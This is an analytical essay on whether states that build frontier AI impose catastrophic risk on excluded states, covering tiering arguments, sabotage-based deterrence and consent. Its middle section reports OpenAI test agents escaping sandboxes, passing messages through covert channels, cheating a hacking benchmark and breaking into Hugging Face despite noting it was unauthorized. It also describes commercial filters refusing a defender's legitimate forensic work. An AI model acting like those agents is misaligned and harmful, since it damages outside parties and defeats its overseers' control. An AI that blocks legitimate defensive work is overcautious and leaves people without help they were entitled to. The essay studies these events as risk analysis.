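# Catastrophic AI risk imposed on states that have no say in frontier development

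## Why a few states would keep building frontier AI, and the reply that they are the danger

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and the work of building its successors. The AI powers are the states where that work happens, chiefly the United States and China. The excluded states are all the others, which either do not build frontier AI or would be barred from building it under some proposed regime. They have no say in whether others build it.

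Governments have two reasons to fear frontier AI. People could use it to do harm that once required the resources of a state, such as engineering a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. Its developers could also lose control of it, so that it acts against their intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. Loss of control is more worrying because several companies aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In this debate, catastrophic risk means a chance of harm on the scale of many millions of deaths, up to human extinction.

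Many proposals for reducing catastrophic AI risk would limit frontier AI development to a few states. A rival view holds that those states create most of the danger and that everyone else bears it without having agreed to it.

### Who builds it, and how far behind the others are

The number of models each country releases gives a rough first picture of which countries build frontier AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, partly for their citations or historical interest, so the count probably makes the smaller builders look stronger than they are.

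Capability is the better measure. According to Epoch AI, American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The gap looks smaller now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it in days, on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot. It scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level, Claude Fable 5.1 from the American company Anthropic, had done so 93 days earlier. The leader on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The comparison covers only publicly released models, and the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

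Every country other than the United States and China is much further back. In October 2026, France's Mistral released the best model from outside those two countries, which puts France third in the world according to Saillofest's *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (2026). But that model scored below downloadable models from four Chinese companies, as Downing reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026). Japan, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have respectable models, many of them built for local languages or business customers, according to Axios's survey *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). One of the most ambitious, Fugu Ultra from Japan's Sakana AI, depends on American laboratories because it gets its results by running on top of their models.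 Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own.

Even renting frontier AI leaves a state dependent on another government's goodwill. In June 2026 Anthropic had just opened Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version. It later lifted the order, but Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, see the episode as the start of a world divided into AI haves and have-nots.

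### The tiering argument

Some people think such a division would be good if the right states managed it. Their case, the tiering argument, has three premises: dangerous capability spreads from whoever reaches it first, each additional developer adds to the chance of a disaster, and inspectors and intelligence services can monitor a handful of developers but could hardly monitor fifty. The conclusion is that everyone outside the handful should abstain, and the handful should make sure they do.

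There is good evidence that frontier capabilities spread. Raschka's 93 days are one measure, and by Epoch AI's figures, the best downloadable models have lagged the closed frontier by about four months across 2026. Some of this spread comes from copying. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities for their own models, a practice known as distillation. But copying may not be the main route, since Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that distillation could not explain how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 was. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments was close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the warning: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

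Why each new developer adds risk is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that every developer has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period, independently of the others. With *n* developers the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure chosen only for illustration, two developers create a risk of about 2% and ten create a risk of about 9.6%. On these assumptions, limiting frontier development to two developers instead of ten removes about four-fifths of the risk.

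The premise that frontier development can be watched rests on hardware. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in a few very large data centres, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Unlike ideas, chips can be counted. But the watching is already imperfect. In a September 2026 analysis included in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

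Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the few who carry on are themselves safe enough. If two leaders each run a 10% risk and eight followers each run a 0.1% risk (again invented numbers), the leaders alone produce a combined risk of 19%, and adding all eight followers raises it to about 19.6%. Excluding the followers would therefore barely reduce the risk. The tiering argument works well when many developers are equally dangerous, but badly when two reckless leaders create most of the danger. Its defenders can fairly answer that followers do not stay followers, and the 93 days rather support this.

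### *Superintelligence Strategy*

The fullest statement of a strategy of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They model their plan on the Cold War and divide it into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

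Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading states already deter one another from racing to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals face ruin whether it loses control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keeps control and can dictate terms to everyone. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project first. They can begin with espionage and covert tampering with the training process, then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and use missiles as a last resort. Data centres are hard to defend against such attacks, and burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, with the site open to sabotage during construction. Because each state expects this response, none makes the attempt.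 Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing an existing situation, not recommending attacks. To keep it stable, they recommend agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones.

Nonproliferation is aimed at actors that threats will not restrain. The strategy would have governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and would record every resale, and chips could report their location and lock themselves if moved to the wrong country. Developers would guard a model's weights, its trained parameters, well enough to keep out terrorists, though the strategy describes keeping out a rival superpower as implausible. States would also agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

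The remaining part, competitiveness, recommends that states make AI chips at home in case China invades Taiwan, attract foreign scientists, secure their drone supply and bring AI into military command. It does not recommend that the leading states build less.

Under the strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the United States and China keep building frontier AI, each held back by the other. The position of other states is less clear. Nonproliferation targets rogue actors, defined as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", and a comparison of policies favours keeping dangerous models within a "multipolar regime with responsible states", but does not name those states. France or India might qualify, but neither has a part in the deterrence unless it can sabotage an American or Chinese data centre and withstand the consequences. The proposed licensing system also builds on the export-control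 office of the US Department of Commerce. The strategy therefore leaves most excluded states under a balance that other states maintain and that they cannot adjust, though it does not order them to abstain from building.

Other versions of the argument favor different groups of states. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that a coalition of democracies share advanced chips among trusted partners and deny them to adversaries. The narrowest version has a single builder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should reach superintelligence first and then impose a safety regime. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists that plan's assumptions: that China would not start a preventive war, that Washington would care about safety once it had won, and, less obviously, that an American monopoly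 would not hand power to a dictator at home.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single American project for similar reasons. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armies want the capabilities it would forbid and that nobody could verify compliance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 game theory paper, disputes the underlying assumption that a pause runs against each state's own interest. Hendrycks and colleagues do not call the leading states safe, however. In a race, they write, officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind, and several powers doing so at once amounts to "global Russian roulette". They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

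### The argument reversed

That passage supplies the excluded states with much of what they need. Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, makes a related case against Amodei's coalition. A pathogen designed with a model's help, or an AI system beyond anyone's control, would not distinguish members from non-members, Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, and countries with weak hospitals and weak cyber defences are among the most exposed. Laid out in steps, the reversal of the tiering argument goes like this:

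1. Most of the catastrophic risk from AI comes from those who build at the frontier.
2. That risk falls on everyone, wherever they live.
3. People in the excluded states have no say in whether or how the building goes on.
4. To impose such a risk on people without giving them a say wrongs them.
5. So the AI powers owe the excluded states oversight, a veto or a halt.

The second premise is the least contested; Hendrycks and colleagues hold that one state's loss of control endangers all states. The first premise is a factual claim about where the risk comes from. The argument for tiering can survive even if much of that claim is true, because a terrorist with an open-weight model is also a danger. But the model a terrorist can download is roughly equivalent to what a frontier laboratory was selling about three months earlier. Because capabilities spread from the frontier, the leading states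 are responsible for some of the risk that defenders of tiering attribute to the followers.

Premise 3 seems to hold even for countries with some leverage. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, writes that the rest of the world "has little say" in how companies build and test the technology, and the June cut-off showed that this is true even of access. Taiwan has leverage because it makes the chips, and Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to find similar chokepoints in the supply chain so that Washington will hesitate to cut them off. Most countries have no chokepoint, and those that do can bargain over access but gain no right to be heard about risk. Premise 4 is a moral claim, and the philosophical literature on consent and domination bears on it.

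### What a state could do under each remedy

The three remedies in the last step are very different. Take Kenya as an example, and suppose an American company plans a training run (the months-long computation that produces a new model) in Texas.

Under oversight, Kenya has the right to learn of a training run in advance, read the safety test results, send inspectors or join an international team, and have its objections heard and recorded. The run goes ahead even if Kenya objects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a weaker version, in which a project run by the United States and its allies could show rivals redacted risk assessments to reassure them without giving away an advantage.

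A veto would let Kenya stop a training run by objecting, whereas in a vote among a group of states it may be outvoted by neighbours who want the new model. The choice matters to the AI powers as well. The same 2025 paper warns that deciding by consensus, or by the other methods it considers, risks either gridlock or the US government being outvoted. Even with a veto in place, a run that no state objects to is as lawful as it would be without one.

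A binding halt makes a frontier training run illegal before anyone has reviewed it. Kenya need not object to the run, but it also cannot consent to it or host one itself, because the halt binds every state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement for such a halt, which would postpone superintelligence for everyone, potentially for decades. The paper acknowledges that the world would go without some useful AI and that the United States would give up its lead.

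Premises 1 to 4 are compatible with all three remedies. Under premise 4, it is wrong to impose the risk on those who have no say, but people disagree about what having a say requires. Someone who accepts the premises and thinks a fair hearing is enough will favor oversight, while someone who thinks a say must include the power to refuse will want a veto. Supporters of a veto will have to explain why governments should hold it, even though they may not speak for their own people, and how about 190 governments could each have one without the first refusal deciding the matter permanently.

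The halt does not follow on either reading. If every excluded state examined the Texas run and agreed to it, nobody would bear the risk without a say, and the complaint in premise 4 would no longer apply. A halt would still forbid the run. Its supporters therefore need a further premise, perhaps that the risk is too large for anyone to accept, or that no government may accept it for people not yet born. They also have to answer excluded states that want the technology. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe foreign governments as afraid of missing the benefits of advanced AI while bearing its harms. A government worried mainly about missing the benefits could see a halt as another decision in which it had no say.

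The AI powers already have something like a veto over each other. Under MAIM, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival thinks the risk unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the resulting stalemate to postpone superintelligence. For a country like Kenya, this would look much like a halt, but it would differ in who ends it. They envision the standoff giving way to slow, "multilaterally supervised" development of superintelligence, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits, but they do not say which states would supervise.

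States exposed to other dangers have pressed for each of these remedies before. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the case shows whether a court will order a state to stop when it intends to continue. In 2017 states without nuclear weapons sought a halt another way, by writing a treaty with a general ban on them. The World Health Organization's supervision of the last smallpox stocks, in the United States and Russia, shows how oversight works and how close it can come to a veto. The cases of dangerous plants near borders and climate change show how much of step 5 international law already grants through due diligence, a state's duty to take all reasonable measures to prevent harm caused from its territory. For AI itself, premise 1 depends on the record of incidents and the estimates of risk. The diplomacy of 2026 tests premise 3 and shows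 which remedy the excluded states choose when they get to ask. The draft treaties test the halt, especially the question of who would decide when it ends.

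## Whether the leading AI states are the main source of danger

Until 2026, the claim that most catastrophic risk from AI comes from the states that develop frontier models rested mainly on forecasts. In June 2026, the US government cut the rest of the world off from one American company's best models. A month later, another American company's models escaped from a test and broke into a third company's servers. Neither event came close to a catastrophe, but they are good evidence of who creates the danger and who gets protection from it.

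### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets shared by developers around the world, had no part in the test that led to the break-in. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its own models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of tasks from university researchers. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the 898 tasks come from real security flaws in popular software such as the Linux kernel. The model has to turn a reported flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string to prove that it succeeded.

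OpenAI ran the test with agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own. Each agent had an isolated virtual computer (a sandbox) without direct internet access. Because agents need to install software, they had access to Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI also switched off the filters that stop its public products from hacking, to measure the most its models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model that it had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The research model did most of what followed.

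According to the technical report that OpenAI later published, the trouble had begun two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file during a training run left a note in Artifactory, a package store, asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, and Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then a team inside the company noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

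The agents got out again the next day. They rebuilt the board by writing messages into folder names and reached the internet through another previously unknown flaw. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

They were looking for the answers to the test, and several inferred that Hugging Face might host them. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents uploaded a dataset designed to exploit Hugging Face's dataset-processing software, which exposed some of the servers' passwords. A second flaw let the agents run commands there. Within 13 hours they went from one process to administrator-level control across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on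 41 of the company's production workers, the processes that handle datasets. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. They then attacked OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident largely to cheating on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Greenblatt and two colleagues from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They found that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. Much of what the agents did after that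 was an attempt to make the cheating count. They had read the public ExploitGym paper, in which a flag counts only if the model got it through the intended flaw, and they spent days trying to satisfy or deceive a scorer that checked for this. OpenAI's scorer did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Some agents recognized that they were out of bounds. One wrote in its working notes that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to its goal. Another hesitated to harm real infrastructure, but a fellow agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

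Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first, through a language model it uses to sort security alerts. It then sought help from the leading American-style commercial services to read a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, but their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. On 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it, and said it had told law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not connect the two events until 20 July, after an alert about its own network, and it went public on 21 July.

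The damage was limited, and nobody was hurt. The agents took some private data, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models and datasets. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

The episode is still strong evidence about the source of danger. No terrorist or pariah state took part, and nobody had leaked or downloaded the model that did most of the work. Even a perfect ban on the spread of frontier AI would not have prevented any step, since any regime that licensed a few developers would surely have licensed OpenAI. The episode was also a small, reversible loss of control. For eleven days the agents acted against their developer's intentions, and nobody stopped them because nobody at the company understood what was happening.

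There are reasons not to read too much into the incident. OpenAI had removed safeguards that it uses in its products and that it says would have detected the behaviour. The agents were pursuing a test score and showed no sign of planning to resist shutdown. Better isolation would have prevented much of what happened. But the warnings in May and June reached people who could have acted, so this was as much a failure of judgement as of engineering. OpenAI was not the only company to have such a failure. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

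### What anyone abroad could do about it

Legal action began in the United States, where a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September, arguing that a company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California itself sued in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*), and OpenAI complained that the state was singling it out. Hugging Face chose to bargain, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for the full record of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

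OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring of 2026, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the incident, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks. The company later filed an incident report with the European Commission, which would not disclose the filing date. The date matters because EU law requires such reports "without undue delay", as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

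The European Commission has stronger powers over AI than almost any other authority outside the leading AI states. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, block their access to the European market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers took effect three weeks too late for the break-in, and the unit that enforces them had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

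The regulatory response was slow. Commission officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July. In October the EU's AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Three months after the event, the Commission, the most powerful regulator among the excluded states, was still asking, among other things, whether the breaches had hit any organisation in the EU. In early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg's sources, but a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

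Even a determined investigation may fail on legal grounds. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and its duties to report serious incidents apply only once a company has put a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. The Commission could argue that the company failed to assess the risks of its internal research, but Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Britain's computer misuse statute dates from 1990, and it is unclear whether negligently releasing a system that goes on to hack people would be an offence.

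Europe has leverage over American companies because they want to sell in its market. That leverage applies to products, but in this case the danger arose before there was a product. A country like Kenya is equally exposed, and its much smaller market gives it less leverage.

### Mythos and the June export order

In results published in May 2026, two months before the break-in, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved 157 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the same hacking test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. Every other model the researchers tried solved fewer than 15. This suggests that two American companies then had most of the world's automated ability to turn software flaws into attacks.

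A model that can find security holes can be used for both attack and defence. An organisation that can run it on its own systems can find and fix the holes before an attacker with a comparable model finds them. When only a few have access, the order in which others get it determines who has time to prepare.

Anthropic made the first of those choices, and by early June its fifteen partner countries had access to Mythos. The European Union had to press for access for months before Anthropic agreed in June. Earlier, Anthropic had passed up a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the model's risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that Brussels would ensure access "if needed" once its new powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Before Anthropic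 agreed, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model of its own.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, overrode Anthropic's choices with a letter requiring the company to get a licence before supplying Mythos or Fable to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the rule covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff, and calls the use of export controls on models and on access to them unprecedented. Anthropic switched both models off rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

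The government did not publish the letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global 2026). The government lifted the restrictions in stages. In late June it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Foreign users had to wait until Lutnick withdrew the order altogether, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on 1 July (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

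A private company chose which countries could start fixing their defences, and then one cabinet official stopped all of them with a letter they could not read. Countries outside the fifteen had no access in the first place, though Mythos could have been used against them just as easily. When Lutnick lifted the order, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means that goods reach a forbidden user. The test concerns American security and does not cover harm abroad, such as the effects of a blackout on a hospital.

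The order addressed a real danger, because each extra government with access to a powerful hacking model is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. By the tiering argument, the order was prudent, if clumsy. But it restricted only foreign access. About a month after it took effect, American-made agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, from inside an American laboratory. No export control could have prevented this. Hugging Face could not get the leading commercial models to examine the attack, so it defended itself with the kind of downloadable Chinese model that a strict nonproliferation policy would try to prevent. Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

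### Estimates of catastrophe

We can learn from the summer's events where one kind of accident starts, but not how likely a vastly larger one is. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so every estimate of its likelihood rests on judgement rather than a count of past cases.

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend, at the frontier laboratory Anthropic. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned with a public warning about extinction, Hubinger personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported both statements in its newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026).

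Surveys give lower estimates on the whole, but the answers are sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. A different group was asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so wording alone doubled the median estimate.

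*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other forecasting questions, gave a median of 0.38%. The two groups remained far apart after months of trying to persuade each other. Their forecasts predate every model discussed in this section.

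Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times the superforecasters' and covers a much shorter period, so the estimates are too far apart to justify a policy that depends on a precise probability. A state deciding whether to object may not need one, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% is over a thousand times Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb.

These numbers mostly measure the size of the danger, not how much of it begins in leading laboratories and how much with people who misuse what the laboratories make. But Hubinger's two statements together give some evidence about the source. If today's models are low-risk and the next decade is not, most of the danger he has in mind lies in models that nobody has built yet, and frontier developers will be the first to build them.

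### The pace of the work, and who can see it

How soon those models arrive depends partly on how much AI speeds up the research. On 5 November 2026, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

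Faster progress gives a laboratory less time to notice a problem like OpenAI's message board and fix it before the next model arrives, though it does not by itself make a model dangerous. The phrase "well-specified tasks" also leaves out much of what researchers do. If the gain comes from using the best models to build better ones, it goes first to whoever already has the best models, which would further concentrate the risk among the leading developers.

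Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable precaution against the spread of AI capabilities, but it leaves an excluded government unable to check the most important claim about how fast its exposure is growing. The government must instead rely on a nonprofit to which the company gave access.

The United Nations has the only scientific body on the subject in which excluded states are the great majority. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has 40 members, including experts from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Uganda and Pakistan. When the panel published its first report in July, its Canadian co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, warned that existing safeguards could not keep up. He cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI systems and said that capabilities were outpacing both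 scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to UN News (2026). Maria Ressa, the co-chair from the Philippines, said in a statement published by the UN that the risks "to our species" were too high on the present course. The panel can inform governments that have no laboratories, but it warns about AI in general and does not apportion blame between the states that build frontier models and the people who later misuse them.

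### The attacks that came with spread

Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that the leading AI states are not the main source of the harm that has already happened. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to models from illicit resellers. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). This was at least seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

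Defenders of the tiering argument predicted this. Thousands of people who could never have built a frontier model can use one that is a few months old, and the number of attacks rises with the number of users. An OpenAI test that went wrong in July did far less damage than these attacks did in total, so a state that counts actual losses would have good reason to make the spread of models its first concern.

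A rise in breach reports could partly reflect more vigilant reporting, and in many of the Japanese cases the role of AI is only suspected. The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and it thought good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. More crime of this kind would not by itself amount to a catastrophic risk. A downloadable model that can help someone cause mass death, such as by designing a pathogen, might pose one, because a single user would be enough.

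The illicit resale of access also makes the two sides of the argument harder to separate. An attacker who uses someone else's paid account runs the model on the developer's machines, so the developer can monitor that traffic and cut it off, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

### Which dangers begin where

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, separates malicious use of AI from malfunctions, which include loss of control. War between the AI powers is a third danger, outside those two categories, that comes from the race itself.

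The worst form of loss of control requires a system more capable than the people overseeing it, and the first such system will by definition belong to whoever is ahead. Developers behind the frontier also pose a risk. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July, and a badly supervised copy of such a model could escape from a small company as easily as from a large one. But by then the frontier laboratories will have been running stronger systems for months, often in private.

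The risk of war between AI powers also comes from the leading states. Hendrycks and colleagues describe covert sabotage and missile strikes on data centres as responses to a rival's lead, so nobody would have a reason to bomb a country with no chance of building superintelligence. Such a country might still suffer from fallout, a disrupted chip supply or a wider nuclear war. The spread of AI capabilities could add to this danger only if it brought more states close enough to the lead to join the race.

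The risk of misuse comes mainly from the spread of AI systems, since it grows with the number of people who have access and with the difficulty of revoking that access. But the systems that spread are the ones frontier developers built a few months earlier.

A simple model shows how much hangs on that dependence. Let $C(t)$ be the capability of the best model at time $t$, and suppose that everyone outside the frontier has the capability of a model from $L$ months before. With $L$ at three or four, as the gap between closed and downloadable models suggests, the monthly risk of catastrophe is roughly

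$$r(t) = f(C(t)) + s(C(t-L)),$$

where $f$ is the risk from the frontier developers and the rivalry between their governments, and $s$ is the risk from everyone who gets the technology later. Complete success at preventing spread would remove $s$ and leave $f$ to rise with each new model. A binding halt on frontier AI would stop $f$ from rising at once, and $s$ from rising $L$ months later, but would remove neither, because models that already exist would remain in use. A government that fears what criminals could do with today's models should therefore prefer controls on spread. One that fears the next few generations should prefer the halt, and if it fears both it needs both.

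The model's weakest point is its assumption that followers never overtake the leader. Chinese laboratories do more than copy, and if the United States stopped alone, they would catch up and then could overtake it. The lead would pass to China after about three months by Raschka's measure of the gap, or about seven by Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn about accidents inside the leading laboratories. The disclosures of summer 2026 came from American companies, and the lack of disclosures from Chinese companies is poor evidence that they are safe.

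This supports a narrower version of the excluded states' claim that the leading AI states are the main source of danger. Loss of control and great-power war, the dangers most likely to cause extinction, start mainly with the leading states, while the daily and growing damage comes from people using AI behind the frontier. If either power paused alone, that would mostly change which of them imposed the larger risk.

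## Whether it is wrong to expose people to catastrophic risk without their consent

If loss of control and great-power war start mainly with the AI powers, it does not follow that those powers wrong anyone by continuing frontier development. People constantly put each other at risk, mostly without asking, and few object. The excluded states need a reason why this case is different. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives the most direct one, beginning with an example set in the back of a taxi.

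### The taxi and the bridge

Suppose you are in a car with your two closest family members, and the bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

Häggström then compares this case with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. The paper is dated 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released the model. The passenger knows the probability of disaster, but nobody can reliably estimate it for a new model. The possible good and the possible harm are both vastly larger in Altman's case. The driver also asked the passenger, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people he may be putting at risk. Häggström thinks all these differences strengthen the case for restraint.

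A useful product in the hands of many millions of people is worth far more than five minutes, so a passenger who refuses the jump could consistently accept the model. The point about asking holds up better because it does not depend on the size of the benefit. Even if the driver had jumped without a word and landed safely, the passengers could still complain that they weren't asked.

The world survived the first atomic test in July 1945 and the release of GPT-5, but neither outcome settles whether the people in charge were entitled to take the risk. Three physicists on the Manhattan Project had looked into whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work highly desirable. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model was probably unable to copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI also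 called for more research, and both projects went ahead.

### The Faust parameter

Restraint cannot mean a risk of zero. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a $10^{-30}$ chance of a fatal crash. Even crossing a street carries some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. So the highest acceptable probability of extinction lies somewhere above $10^{-30}$, and the argument is about where. One in a million sounds small. But with 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

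$$8\times10^{9}\times10^{-6}=8{,}000,$$

which is a great many for one product.

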